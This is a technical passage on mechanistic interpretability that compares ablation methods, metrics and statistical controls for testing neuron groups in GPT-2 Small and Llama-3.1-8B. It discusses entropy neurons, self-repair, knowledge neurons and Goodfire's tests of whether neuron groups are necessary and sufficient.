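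A rough guide to the size of the disturbance is the average squared change in the activation. For a neuron with mean μ and variance σ², the usual replacements give these values:

| Replacement | Average squared change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | σ² + μ² | Unusual for a neuron that is nearly always active |
| Mean | σ² | May be a value the neuron rarely takes |
| Most common value, m | σ² + (μ − m)² | Depends on how one sorts activations into bins |
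| Value from unrelated text | 2σ² | Brings in irrelevant information |
| Original plus noise of variance τ² | τ² | Leaves the original information in place |

For a neuron that rarely fires, the choice among the three fixed values hardly matters. If its activation is −0.05 on 99% of tokens and 3 on the rest, its mean is about −0.02 and its most common value is −0.05, both close to zero. The choice matters more for a neuron that fires often, such as number 2928 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. This neuron is active on 91.4% of tokens and, according to Balogh, has a mean activation of 0.79. Setting it to zero removes a large constant contribution as well as the part that varies with the text.

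The mean also depends on the text used to compute it. If a researcher tests a group of neurons linked to year tokens by replacing their activations with their means on prompts about years, the ablation preserves whatever the group does on all such prompts. That may be what makes a year likely. Averaging over general text avoids this problem.

Resampling has the advantage of giving the neuron a value that it takes on some text. The new values for an ablated group should all come from the same position in the same text. Otherwise, neurons that normally fire together will receive combinations of values that never occur.

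Pochinkov and colleagues compared the methods on attention neurons, the numbers that an attention head produces just before its output weights are applied. In Mistral 7B, they replaced the values of a random half of these neurons. The share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the most common value, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. With values taken from random or generated text, it fell to between 18% and 27%. The most common value reduced accuracy the least even though the mean gives a smaller squared change, so the size of the change does not alone determine the loss of accuracy. In a vision model, the effects of the three fixed values did not differ significantly.

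They did not test GPT-2 or any MLP neurons, and replacing half of a model's attention neurons is far more drastic than ablating one group. For GPT-2, replacing activations with their mean over general text is still a reasonable default, with zero and resampled values as checks. If an effect appears with only one kind of replacement, damage from off-distribution activations is a likely explanation. There is little reason to use noise, which also disturbs silent neurons.

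### Loss, logit difference and KL divergence

Three measures are in common use. The loss on the target token is −ln p, where p is the token's probability, and its unit is the nat. The logit difference is the target's logit minus that of a chosen rival. KL divergence sums up the change over the whole vocabulary. They can disagree about the same ablation, as these invented results for "The year after 1969 is" show:

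| Effect of the ablation | "1970" | "1971" | "the" | Rise in loss | Change in logit difference, "1970" − "1971" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halves the odds of both years against "the" | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Halves the odds of "1970" against both others | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.26 | −0.69 | 0.05 |
| Moves probability from "1971" to "the" | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | +1.39 | 0.19 |

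The last ablation, the earlier example of a large KL divergence, leaves the loss unchanged. A researcher who measured only the logit difference would miss the effect of the first ablation, which makes the model less likely to name any year. The loss on certain tokens is the natural main measure for testing a claim that a group helps to predict them. The logit difference suits narrower claims, such as that a group determines whether the model favors " a" or " an".

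One also has to decide whether to let increases and decreases in loss cancel. Balogh set five neurons in the last layer to zero and found that perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose by only 0.2% overall, but rose by 2.4% on one kind of token and fell by 0.4% on another. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, avoided such cancellation by averaging the absolute change in loss. That average can't show whether a neuron helps or harms. It is also above zero for any neuron that affects the loss at all, so it needs a baseline, for which they used 100 randomly chosen neurons.

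### Specificity and matched random sets

With the loss as the measure, a group's specificity is

specificity = (average rise in loss on the group's tokens) − (average rise in loss on other tokens)

To see whether this number is unusual, one ablates 1,000 random sets of neurons on the same prompts and calculates the specificity of each for the same tokens. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random sets with at least the group's specificity) / (1 + number of random sets)

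Here are two invented cases in which the random sets have an average specificity of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.03 nats.

In the first invented case, ablating a supposed group for years raises the loss by 0.05 nats on years and 0.03 on other tokens, so its specificity is 0.02. If the specificities of the 1,000 random sets follow a normal distribution, about 250 of them will have a specificity at least that high. That makes p about 0.25, so the result is not evidence that the group is specific to years.

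In invented case 2, the loss on years rises by 0.45 and on other tokens by 0.05, so the specificity is 0.40. No random set reaches this value, so p is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The typical probability of a correct year falls to e^−0.45, or 64%, of its former value, compared with 95% for other tokens.

With 1,000 random sets, p can't be lower than about 0.001 however large the effect, so it helps to report the specificity and the spread of the random values alongside p.

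For a fair comparison, the random sets must match the group in layer, activation frequency and output weight length. A simple way to do this in GPT-2 Small is to sort each layer's neurons into five bands by how often they are active, then split each band into five by the length of their output weights. This gives 25 bins per layer, each with about 123 neurons. For every neuron in the group, one then draws another from the same bin, excluding the group's own members. Layer matters because early neurons can affect all later layers. Frequency matters because an ablation hardly changes a silent neuron, and length matters because longer output weights change the residual stream more.

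Random sets matched to the group neuron by neuron may still be an unfair comparison. If 25 neurons fire together and have parallel output weights, their combined contribution is five times as long as that of 25 equally strong neurons whose weights point in unrelated directions. Ablating the group may then do more general damage than ablating the matched sets, so it is worth checking that the effect on the group's tokens is also larger than the effect of ablating random sets that raise the loss on other tokens by a similar amount.

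Separating a mechanism from a correlate also requires a stricter control than random sets matched on average activity. Neurons that are often active on average may be inactive when the model predicts a year, so a group selected for being active then has an unfair advantage over them. The stricter random sets contain neurons from outside the group that are just as active when the next token is a year. If ablating the group harms year prediction no more than ablating these sets, the group's activity was informative, but its members matter no more to the prediction than other neurons active then.

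The comparison tokens also need to be matched for frequency and for how well the intact model predicts them. This matters because some neurons change the model's overall confidence, as discussed below.

With 200 clusters to test, the Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.00025, which no cluster could meet with 1,000 random sets; at least 3,999 would be needed. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, clusters with the minimum p-value of 1/1,001 would pass if there were at least four of them. With either method, the researcher has to count every cluster tested, including those dropped because they looked unpromising. As with the labels, the test prompts should be new.

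### Backup components and self-repair

An ablation can miss a real mechanism when another component has the same effect. Suppose two groups of neurons each add 3 to the logit of "1970", and no other component favours it over its only rival. With both groups intact, "1970" leads by 6 and has a probability of 0.998. Removing one group leaves a lead of 3 and a probability of 0.953, so the loss rises by only 0.046 nats. Removing both raises it by 0.69 nats. The logit difference would show one group's full contribution here, because it doesn't level off as the probability approaches 1.

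Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and researchers traced the name to a few attention heads that copy it. When they ablated these heads, other heads that had done little of this copying began to do more, and the researchers called them backup name movers. McGrath and colleagues (2023) observed similar compensation between layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and named it the Hydra effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found this compensation, also called self-repair, in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied from prompt to prompt.

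Comparing direct and total effects can expose self-repair. For the direct effect, one keeps the later layers' outputs from the normal run, changes only the group's own contribution to the final residual stream, and computes the logits. For the total effect, one lets the later layers run on the altered stream. These invented changes in the target's logit show how to read the comparison:

| Direct effect | Total effect | Likely explanation |
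|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | −2.0 | The group raises the token directly and nothing compensates |
| −2.0 | −0.5 | Later layers offset 75% of the direct effect |
| 0 | −2.0 | The group works through later layers |
| 0 | 0 | The group has no role here, or a duplicate gives later layers the same information |

A direct effect of −2.0 with a total effect of −0.5 still has two possible explanations. A backup may have taken over after the ablation, so the total effect understates what the group normally does. Or a later layer may always cancel three-quarters of what the group adds, and has nothing to cancel once the group is removed. Rushing and Nanda call this second kind of recovery anti-erasure, and here the total effect is the right estimate of the group's normal contribution. To tell the two apart, one can check whether the later layer already opposes the group in the normal run.

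### Effects through the final normalisation

Neurons in the last layer have no later layers to act through, but they can still affect the output indirectly through the final normalisation. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron of this kind in their retrained GPT-2 Medium. Stolfo and colleagues later worked out how such neurons, which they call entropy neurons, operate in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, so a less confident prediction has higher entropy. The researchers looked for neurons in the last layer with long output weights and an unusually even effect on all logits, and selected neurons 584, 1611, 2123, 2378, 2870 and 2910. The output weights of all six lie almost entirely in about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, which the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. The neurons can therefore act through the normalisation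 without directly favouring any token.

Suppose the final vector has length 10 without such a neuron, and the neuron adds a component of length 7.5 at right angles to it. The combined length is √(10² + 7.5²) = 12.5. Removing the neuron makes the normalisation divide by 10 instead of 12.5, which multiplies the logit differences by 1.25. In a two-token vocabulary, a lead of 2 becomes 2.5 and the favoured token's probability rises from 0.88 to 0.92, although the neuron contained no information about either token.

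To measure this, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its mean and calculated the change in loss twice, once with the new divisor and once with the original:

total effect = average of |loss with the neuron at its mean − original loss|

direct effect = the same, but with the normalisation's divisor held at its original value

The share of the effect that runs through the normalisation is 1 − direct/total. Over 25,600 tokens, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly for the 100 random neurons, but they differed greatly for the entropy neurons, the strongest of which had a share of about 80%.

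Entropy neurons could easily give a misleading result in a test of specificity. In a two-token vocabulary again, suppose that removing an entropy neuron multiplies the logit difference by 1.2. If the correct token had a probability of 0.9, it rises to 0.933 and the loss falls by 0.04 nats, but if it had a probability of 0.1, it falls to 0.067 and the loss rises by 0.40. A group that contains an entropy neuron could therefore reach a specificity of 0.4 or more just because its tokens are hard to predict and the comparison tokens are easy. The p-value would also be low, because hardly any random set would contain a comparable neuron. Matching tokens by their original probability largely removes the problem. Repeating the ablation with the original divisor shows how much of the effect depends on the normalisation.

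Neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small makes the model less confident when copying, an effect that can't be inferred from the neuron's correlation with repeated text. When the model reads a passage of 100 tokens twice in a row, the neuron's average activation rises during the repeat, so someone might label it a neuron for copying. To test its effect, the researchers prevented its activation in the repeat from exceeding its average in the first copy. The model became more confident, with entropy falling by up to 70%, and by up to 20% on natural text with short repeats. The neuron therefore slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but limits the loss when the model would otherwise be confidently wrong.

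Stolfo and colleagues also describe token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If a neuron lowers the logit by 0.1 for each unit of log frequency, a token 1,000 times rarer than another gains 0.1 × ln(1,000), or about 0.69, relative to it, which roughly doubles its odds against that token. Ablating the neuron would harm rare tokens more than common ones, so a cluster of rare names might seem to depend on it only because the names are rare. The main evidence comes from another model, Pythia 410M. They found such neurons in GPT-2 Small too, but their effect was much weaker than the entropy neurons'. Because OpenAI did not release GPT-2's training text, they estimated token frequencies from 500 million tokens of substitute text.

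### Knowledge neurons

The longest dispute over whether neurons have the functions attributed to them concerns knowledge neurons. Dai and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, a model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. They scored neurons with integrated gradients, which measures how an answer's probability responds as activations rise from zero to their actual values. They identified small sets of neurons for individual facts and reported that suppressing these neurons made the correct answer less likely.

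Niu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, found that the methods used to edit facts by changing such neurons also work on grammatical patterns, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and a noun. They do not deny that changing the neurons changes the output, but they concluded that the neurons may contain patterns in the use of words, and that calling these patterns knowledge is at best an oversimplification. Both sides can therefore accept the causal effect and still disagree about whether the neurons store knowledge. Settling this for a supposed Paris neuron would require prompts that express the same fact in other words, and prompts that call for "Paris" without requiring the fact. The objection matters less for a group of neurons that is only claimed to promote the token "Paris".

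Balogh applied Dai and colleagues' scoring method to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, with 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons appeared among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, whereas the top neurons should have differed between prompts if the layer stored separate facts in separate neurons. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points, and lowered it in only one case. Copying the top neurons' activations from one country's prompt to another's never transferred the capital, though he tried only five pairs.

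He concludes that the neurons direct the prediction and the facts come from earlier in the model. Because the same neurons recur, it is hard to believe that each one stores a single fact, but the rise in probability has another possible explanation. Two of the eight neurons, 1611 and 2910, are entropy neurons. If removing the set made the model more confident, a correct answer that already ranked first would become more likely even if the neurons had never suppressed it. Comparing the answer with other capitals while holding the normalisation's divisor fixed would help to decide between the two explanations.

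If one scales a single neuron from zero to its actual activation, its integrated gradient equals the effect of zeroing it. Removing any one neuron with a high positive score should therefore lower the answer's probability. Balogh found the opposite, possibly because the neurons interact or because the ranking included large negative scores. He tested only the last layer of one small model, so his experiment provides little evidence about earlier layers, where Geva and colleagues found in 2023 that MLPs promote correct answers.

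### Diagnostic neurons in GPT-2 Small

More broadly, *Darkness Visible* aims to describe the last MLP layer as a readable program. Balogh names 27 neurons. Seven of them are usually active on ordinary text, and he calls how many of the seven fire at a given position the "consensus". The layer raises the probability of the correct next token by an average of 0.187 when none of the seven fires, and lowers it by 0.020 when all of them do. Another neuron, 2123, is strongly active on 11.3% of tokens, mostly when the consensus is low.

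Someone who saw only these activations might conclude that neuron 2123 switches the layer between two modes. But zeroing it changes perplexity by less than 0.1%. Balogh himself calls the program "diagnostic, not causal" and compares the neuron to a vote counter whose removal doesn't change the election. He also ablated the 20 neurons that he assigns to the exceptional mode, in three tiers:

| Neurons set to zero | Number | Change in perplexity | 95% interval |
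|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | +0.2% | +0.1% to +0.4% |
| Differentiators | 10 | +1.3% | +0.9% to +1.7% |
| Specialists | 5 | −0.3% | −0.6% to −0.1% |
| All three tiers | 20 | +2.1% | +1.6% to +2.5% |

The Core neurons supply 54% of the length of the layer's output in the exceptional mode, yet removing them has almost no effect on average, so the size of a neuron's output is evidently a poor guide to its importance. The intervals show that these small effects are not just due to the choice of text sample. However, Balogh does not compare them with the effects of removing random neurons, so we cannot tell whether 2.1% is a lot for 20 neurons of this size and activity. Removing all three tiers together also has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately, which suggests that the tiers partly compensate for one another.

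Five of the six neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied are also among Balogh's 27, though he describes them differently. Three of these five, including 2123, belong to the Core, which he says pushes the prediction towards words such as "the", "in" and "and". If their output weights lie almost entirely in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, those words reflect only a small part of each vector. This may also explain why such large outputs change perplexity so little.

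"Not causal" is too strong a description of neuron 2123, because an entropy neuron can raise the loss on some tokens and lower it on others, with little change on average. When Stolfo and colleagues suppressed neuron 2123 on repeated text, the model's entropy rose slightly. Balogh's result is good evidence that the neuron does not control the layer's two modes, but not that it has no effect.

### OpenAI's ablation scoring

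OpenAI scored GPT-4's descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL by having GPT-4 predict each neuron's activations from its description. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, although the vast majority scored poorly. The score was mostly the correlation between predicted and real activations, so it doesn't show what a neuron does. As OpenAI notes, a neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help to count sentences.

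OpenAI also devised a causal score. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the formula, which amounts to

ablation score = 1 − D_simulated / D_mean

Here D_simulated is the average change in the model's predictions when the predicted activations replace the real ones, and D_mean is the average change when the neuron's mean activation replaces the real ones. Both are measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that compares each distribution with the average of the two. A perfect prediction scores 1, and one only as good as the mean scores 0. If mean ablation causes a divergence of 0.010 and the predicted activations cause 0.008, the score is 0.2.

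Calculating ablation scores took a lot of computation, so OpenAI mostly used correlation instead. But a moderate correlation corresponds to a much lower ablation score. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the error in the activation. A suitably scaled prediction with correlation r reduces the average squared error by a share of r², so its ablation score should be about r². A correlation of 0.8 gives 0.64, while Atkinson and Feucht's average score of 0.147 in layer 10 gives only 0.02. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports this quadratic relationship in ResNet-50, an image network. It also notes that most of OpenAI's explanations had ablation scores very close to zero on randomly chosen text.

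Even the correlation can overstate what a description captures. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) re-examined 400 of the neurons and found that a benchmark predictor given only passage-level information scored higher than GPT-4's predictions. So a good score doesn't show that a description identifies the right tokens within a passage, which is necessary for ablating specific tokens.

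Huang and colleagues tested how useful neuron descriptions are for choosing a group of neurons. For concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, they ranked the neurons of GPT-2 XL by how well a description of that concept scored for each neuron, then copied the activations of the top-ranked neurons from one prompt into another. For most tasks, this changed the answer as expected about as often as copying the activations of the same number of random neurons. Only the neurons chosen for numbers did better.

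A third ranking did much better than either. It was based on how active neurons were on words for the concept and how quiet they were on other words in the test prompts, without using the descriptions. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Correlates can therefore help locate a mechanism if researchers measure the correlation directly on the relevant prompts. But 20% of a layer in GPT-2 XL is 1,280 neurons. In the middle and later layers, neurons had a causal effect only when the researchers changed them in several consecutive layers at once.

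## Testing a whole group for necessity and sufficiency

Huang and colleagues had to choose a concept before they could choose neurons to test. Shilov and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, instead used an algorithm to find groups of neurons without specifying what the groups should do. They then ablated each group as a whole on new prompts. They worked on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, rather than on GPT-2.

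### From prompts to candidate groups

The search begins by scoring how much each neuron matters for a single prediction. At the last token of a prompt, the score of a neuron with activation h is

score = | h × ∂ log p(top token) / ∂h |

The derivative measures how fast the log probability of the model's top prediction changes as the activation rises. Multiplying it by the activation h estimates how much the log probability would change if the activation dropped to zero. With an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.15, the score is 0.3, so zeroing the neuron should lower the log probability by about 0.3. The score is an absolute value, so a neuron that lowers the top token's probability can score as high as one that raises it.

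Zeroing every neuron in the first 30 layers separately would take 430,080 runs per prompt. The score needs only one forward and one backward pass for all of them, but it treats a nonlinear relationship as linear. To check the score, Shilov and colleagues tested whether it identified neurons in layer 18 that earlier work had linked to addition. The 40 neurons with the highest average scores included 17 of the 28 linked to plain addition and 14 of the 15 linked to questions about weekdays. Choosing 40 neurons from that layer at random would find an average of 0.08 of the 28.

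They scored about ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text, and kept the top five neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that often appeared together, using the z-score described earlier. They left out the last two layers because importance there seemed to be spread over more neurons, even on a single prompt.

They divided the graph with the Leiden algorithm of Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018). *From Louvain to Leiden* showed that the Louvain algorithm can return groups whose members are barely connected. If one neuron is the only link between two halves of a group and Louvain moves it to another group, the halves may stay together with no link between them, because Louvain can move single nodes and merge groups but can't split a group. In that paper's experiments, up to 25% of Louvain's groups were badly connected and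 up to 16% were disconnected. Leiden guarantees connected groups by adding a step that can split a group before the algorithm treats it as a single node.

The choice of objective also matters, because maximizing modularity can merge small groups in a large graph. *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection* (Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov, 2011) illustrates this with a ring of groups, each joined to its neighbours by single links. If each group has six neurons, all linked to one another, maximizing modularity merges neighbouring groups once the ring has more than 32 groups. The Constant Potts Model, which Shilov's team used, merges them only if the resolution γ is below 1/36, however long the ring is. A six-neuron mechanism in a graph with thousands of neurons is therefore more likely to remain a separate group under the Constant Potts Model.

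Shilov and colleagues used six values of γ. The best single value was 256, whose groups accounted for 5.7% of prompts in the later tests. All six values together accounted for 10.3%, and adding eight more values raised this by less than 0.1 percentage points. After the partition, the team removed the 17 always-on neurons from the groups and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

### Three tests on the same layers

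A group may have members in many layers and yet matter in only some of them on a given prompt. Shilov and colleagues therefore tested each group on various sets of its layers. For each set they ran three ablations at the last token, using zero as the replacement value, and measured the KL divergence from the original prediction:

- *Community necessity:* remove the group's members in these layers. The KL divergence must be at least 0.7.
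- *Sufficiency:* remove every MLP neuron in these layers except the group's members and the always-on neurons. The KL divergence must be at most 0.2.
- *Layer necessity:* remove every MLP neuron in these layers except the always-on neurons. The KL divergence must be at least 0.7.

If the model was certain of the next token, a KL divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability fell to about 50%, and 0.2 means it fell to about 82%.

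Sufficiency is meaningless without layer necessity. Suppose other parts of the model have already settled the next token, so that removing two whole MLP layers gives a KL divergence of only 0.02. Keeping a few neurons in those layers and removing the rest will also give about 0.02, even if the neurons do nothing. An empty group would pass. These invented results show how the three tests work together:

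| Group removed | Only the group kept | Whole layers removed | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.5 | The group does what these layers contribute to the prediction |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | These layers don't matter on this prompt |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | The group can do the job, but so can other neurons in these layers |
| 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | The prediction needs the group, but also needs other neurons in these layers |

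Only the first row passes. Even there, the attention heads and all the other MLP layers are still active, so the group is sufficient for the tested layers' contribution, not for the whole prediction.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One of the groups promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". It acts one token later than Miller and Neo's neuron in GPT-2 Large, which promotes " an" itself. The full group passed all three tests on 20,339 held-out prompts, and 99.7% of these ended in "an". This percentage doesn't measure how often the model depends on the group when a prompt ends in "an".

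To find out, Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them. They focused on six of the group's neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. These layers also contain four always-on neurons.

| Neurons removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six members | 4.99 | 0.42 |
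| All except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six members and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token had an average probability of 0.57 in the intact model, so removing the six neurons usually destroys the prediction. Keeping only those six and the always-on neurons (ten of 86,016 neurons) nearly preserves it. For example, the intact model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", at a probability of 0.75. Without the six neurons, its top prediction is "crucial", which fits the meaning but not the article "an".

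Removing the six neurons does more harm than removing nearly all the neurons in these layers. This may be because other neurons in these layers promote words with the right meaning, whatever their first letter. Removing only the six would leave nothing in these layers to counter the push towards "crucial", while removing nearly all of the neurons would also remove that push.

For a few prompts, the group is hardly necessary. For instance, the model can complete the stock phrase "to give you an" with "example" without relying on the group.

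The team also removed six random neurons, which left most predictions nearly unchanged, but this is a weak control because the random neurons were not matched for activity. The sufficiency result is more convincing, because keeping six neurons with no special role would presumably leave the prediction about as damaged as keeping only the always-on neurons does.

### Removing every combination of members

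There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to keep some of the six members and remove the rest. Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 on 100 prompts on which the group had passed. All other MLP neurons in the six layers, except the always-on ones, were removed in every trial, so they could not make up for a missing member. The table lists the members by layer, since each layer has one.

| Members kept | Average KL divergence |
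|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 14 alone | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has by far the largest effect on its own, but removing it barely weakens the group's effect. The researchers call this redundant voting, meaning that the members contribute unequally to the same outcome and can partly replace one another.

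Simple addition can produce this pattern, as in the earlier example of two groups that each add 3 to the logit of "1970". If the six neurons together give words with a vowel a larger lead than those words need, removing one neuron has little visible effect.

Ablating any one of the six neurons changes the KL divergence by about 0.01 or less, so the individual effects add up to about 0.06 at most. Ablating all six together raises it by 4.5. A researcher who ranked neurons by their individual effects would probably have discarded the whole group, including the layer 14 neuron that is nearly sufficient on its own.

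Other groups behave differently. For example, seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 help the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as "Delta" after a sentence about malware disguised as Delta.exe. Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raises the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Ablating neurons one at a time would find this neuron immediately, but researchers can't know in advance which kind of group they are testing.

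*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the difference in terms of logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, so removing any one stops it. An OR gate needs only one, so removing one of two active inputs changes nothing. An ADDER gate sums its inputs, so each has a visible effect. Removing components from a normal run therefore reveals the inputs of AND and ADDER gates but can miss those of OR gates. Restoring components in a corrupted run reveals the inputs of OR and ADDER gates but can miss those of AND gates.

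Most methods for finding circuits rely on removing components, so they can miss components that substitute for each other. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) demonstrated this problem in a toy transformer that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), which equals 1 if x, y or both are 1. When both are 1, removing either one leaves the output unchanged. None of the three search methods in that study identified both inputs.

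The "an" group behaves much like an OR gate with inputs of unequal strength, and the layer-23 neuron behaves like an input to an AND gate. Helm-Burger's causal tracing restored one neuron at a time in a corrupted run, so it could in principle have detected a neuron like the one in layer 14 but would have missed neurons that work only in combination.

There is direct evidence of the same blind spot in GPT-2 Small, although it comes from attention heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 heads by their importance for completing sentences such as the one about Mary and John. Eight were known backups for the three heads that normally copy the name. When the study removed heads one at a time from the intact model, a backup outranked a head that wasn't a backup only 60% of the time, against 50% for a random ranking. With the three main heads already removed, the figure was 94%.

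A precaution that takes little compute is to test each neuron in a group twice, once by removing only that neuron and once by removing all the others. Including the full group and the case where all of it is removed, a group of six needs 14 conditions, compared with 64 for testing every combination. A 32-neuron group that Shilov and colleagues link to closing parentheses needs 66 instead of 4.3 billion. These tests still miss some combinations, such as two pairs of neurons where either pair is enough but no single neuron is. Testing random subsets of the group, like those used to estimate the Shapley values that interested Helm-Burger, would catch some of these.

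### Coverage and the shuffled groups

Shilov and colleagues found that at least one group passed all three tests on 10.3% of held-out prompts. They call these prompts "explained", though the explanation may cover only one layer's contribution. The share falls to 8.7% if a single group must pass on at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% if it must pass on at least twelve. Groups of at most 16 neurons are enough to explain 6.7% of held-out prompts.

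A language model sorted 5,281 of the groups by function. Groups for common phrases, such as "each other", were the most numerous at 42.3%. Another 19.5% mainly suppressed a particular word, as two neurons in layer 29 do with "fraction". Grammar groups made up only 2.9%, but they covered 15.3% of the prompts that any classified group explained. Groups for a topic, such as football vocabulary, made up 9.0% and covered 3.0% of those prompts. These proportions suggest that the topic clusters Helm-Burger tried to impair were an unpromising choice. The researchers treat the labels as illustrations and warn that some may be wrong or too broad.

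A coverage of 10.3% means little without knowing how often arbitrary groups would pass. The team measured this in a separate experiment based on one million prompts. They took the groups that had explained at least one prompt and shuffled the neurons among them within each layer. Every shuffled group had the same size and the same layers as the original, and every neuron belonged to as many groups as before. Only the companions changed. The same experiment also compared different ways of scoring neurons:

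| How the groups were made | Prompts explained by up to 10,000 groups |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone (three versions) | 2.53–2.74% |
| Activation × gradient, then shuffled | 2.91% |

The real groups explained more than three times as many prompts as the shuffled ones, so the grouping matters. But shuffled groups also passed the tests. The paper doesn't explain why, though their design suggests several reasons.

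If a single neuron accounts for most of its layer's effect on some prompt, any group that contains it can pass the test on that layer, whatever the other members do. Shuffling keeps the neuron in its layer but groups it with different neurons, and a test on that layer alone ignores members in other layers. The shuffled groups also consist entirely of neurons from groups that had already explained something. These random combinations of important neurons are a much harder baseline to beat than random neurons would be.

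Each group also has many chances to pass. If the team tested every consecutive run in a group's list of layers, a group with members in six layers could pass in any of 21 runs for each prompt. A prompt counts as explained if any one of thousands of groups passes. The shuffled groups explained about 24,800 of the 852,263 test prompts, an average of 2.5 newly explained prompts for each of 10,000 groups. The ten best shuffled groups together explained less than 0.2% of prompts.

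A group that passed on only two or three prompts may therefore be no better than a shuffled one. The "an" group passed on more than 20,000 prompts, nearly all of which shared an obvious feature, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The total coverage figure for at least four layers is probably more trustworthy than the figure for one, because a single strong neuron can't pass on four layers. Testing shuffled groups under the same four-layer requirement would settle this, but the paper gives no such figure.

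Groups made by clustering neurons on activation alone explained slightly fewer prompts than the shuffled groups did. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the gradient had helped to select the neurons in the shuffled groups. Still, it suggests that grouping neurons because they fire together is a poor way to find the ones a prediction depends on.

### Limits of the search

Scores and ablations apply only to the last token of each prompt. Shilov and colleagues give the example of "2+5=", where some neurons might read the numbers at earlier positions and others might add them at the end. The method could find the neurons that add the numbers but not their connection to the neurons that read them.

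Each partition is also disjoint, meaning that no two of its groups share a neuron, which has the drawbacks for polysemantic neurons described earlier. Pooling six partitions allows some overlap, since a neuron can belong to one group at γ = 64 and another at γ = 512.

The search is also limited because its results depend on the text and the resolution. A mechanism for a rare construction may appear on too few prompts to form links. A behaviour without a group may therefore still depend on a small set of neurons that the search failed to find. However, repeating the search for the best six resolutions on the training prompts alone gave the same six values, and coverage was almost the same on training and held-out prompts, so the choice of resolutions is not specific to one sample.

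### Running the procedure on GPT-2 Small

Nobody appears to have published results from this procedure on any GPT-2 model. The closest group test is in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025). Liu, Gao and colleagues applied independent component analysis, a method borrowed from brain imaging, to the outputs of GPT-2 Small's MLP layers. The method splits a mixture of signals into sources that are as statistically independent as possible, and they treated the entries with large values in one source as a group.

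In a model fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive, masking ten groups, which made up less than 2% of the entries, lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 54.4%. Masking a random 15% of entries lowered it only to 90.8%. Keeping only ten groups gave 52.0%, about the same as guessing. With 512 sources instead of ten, the groups contained 1,357 entries, and keeping only those restored accuracy to 91.6%.

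Liu and colleagues counted the entries of each layer's output, which gives 12 × 768 = 9,216 units, and Helm-Burger may have done the same. These results are therefore not about neurons in the sense used here. Independent component analysis also probably favours entries that vary a lot, so the random sets should have matched the selected entries in variance. Liu and colleagues don't report keeping 1,357 random entries for comparison, so it is hard to tell how special the retained ones are.

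The Goodfire procedure itself would be easy to adapt. Each GPT-2 neuron has a single activation to score and replace. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) used TransformerLens, a software library that gives access to the intermediate values of GPT-2's MLP layers. With about one sixty-fifth of Llama's parameters, the model is also far cheaper to run. But several settings would have to change:

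| Setting | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons kept per layer | 5 of 14,336 | Try 1 to 5 of 3,072 |
| Layers in the graph | First 30 of 32 | Probably the first 11 of 12 |
| Minimum number of shared prompts | 5 | Much higher if 5 neurons per layer are kept |
| Resolutions | 32 to 1,024 | Rescale to the new link weights |
| Always-on neurons | 17 | Identify again |
| Replacement value | Zero | Mean over general text, with zero as a check |

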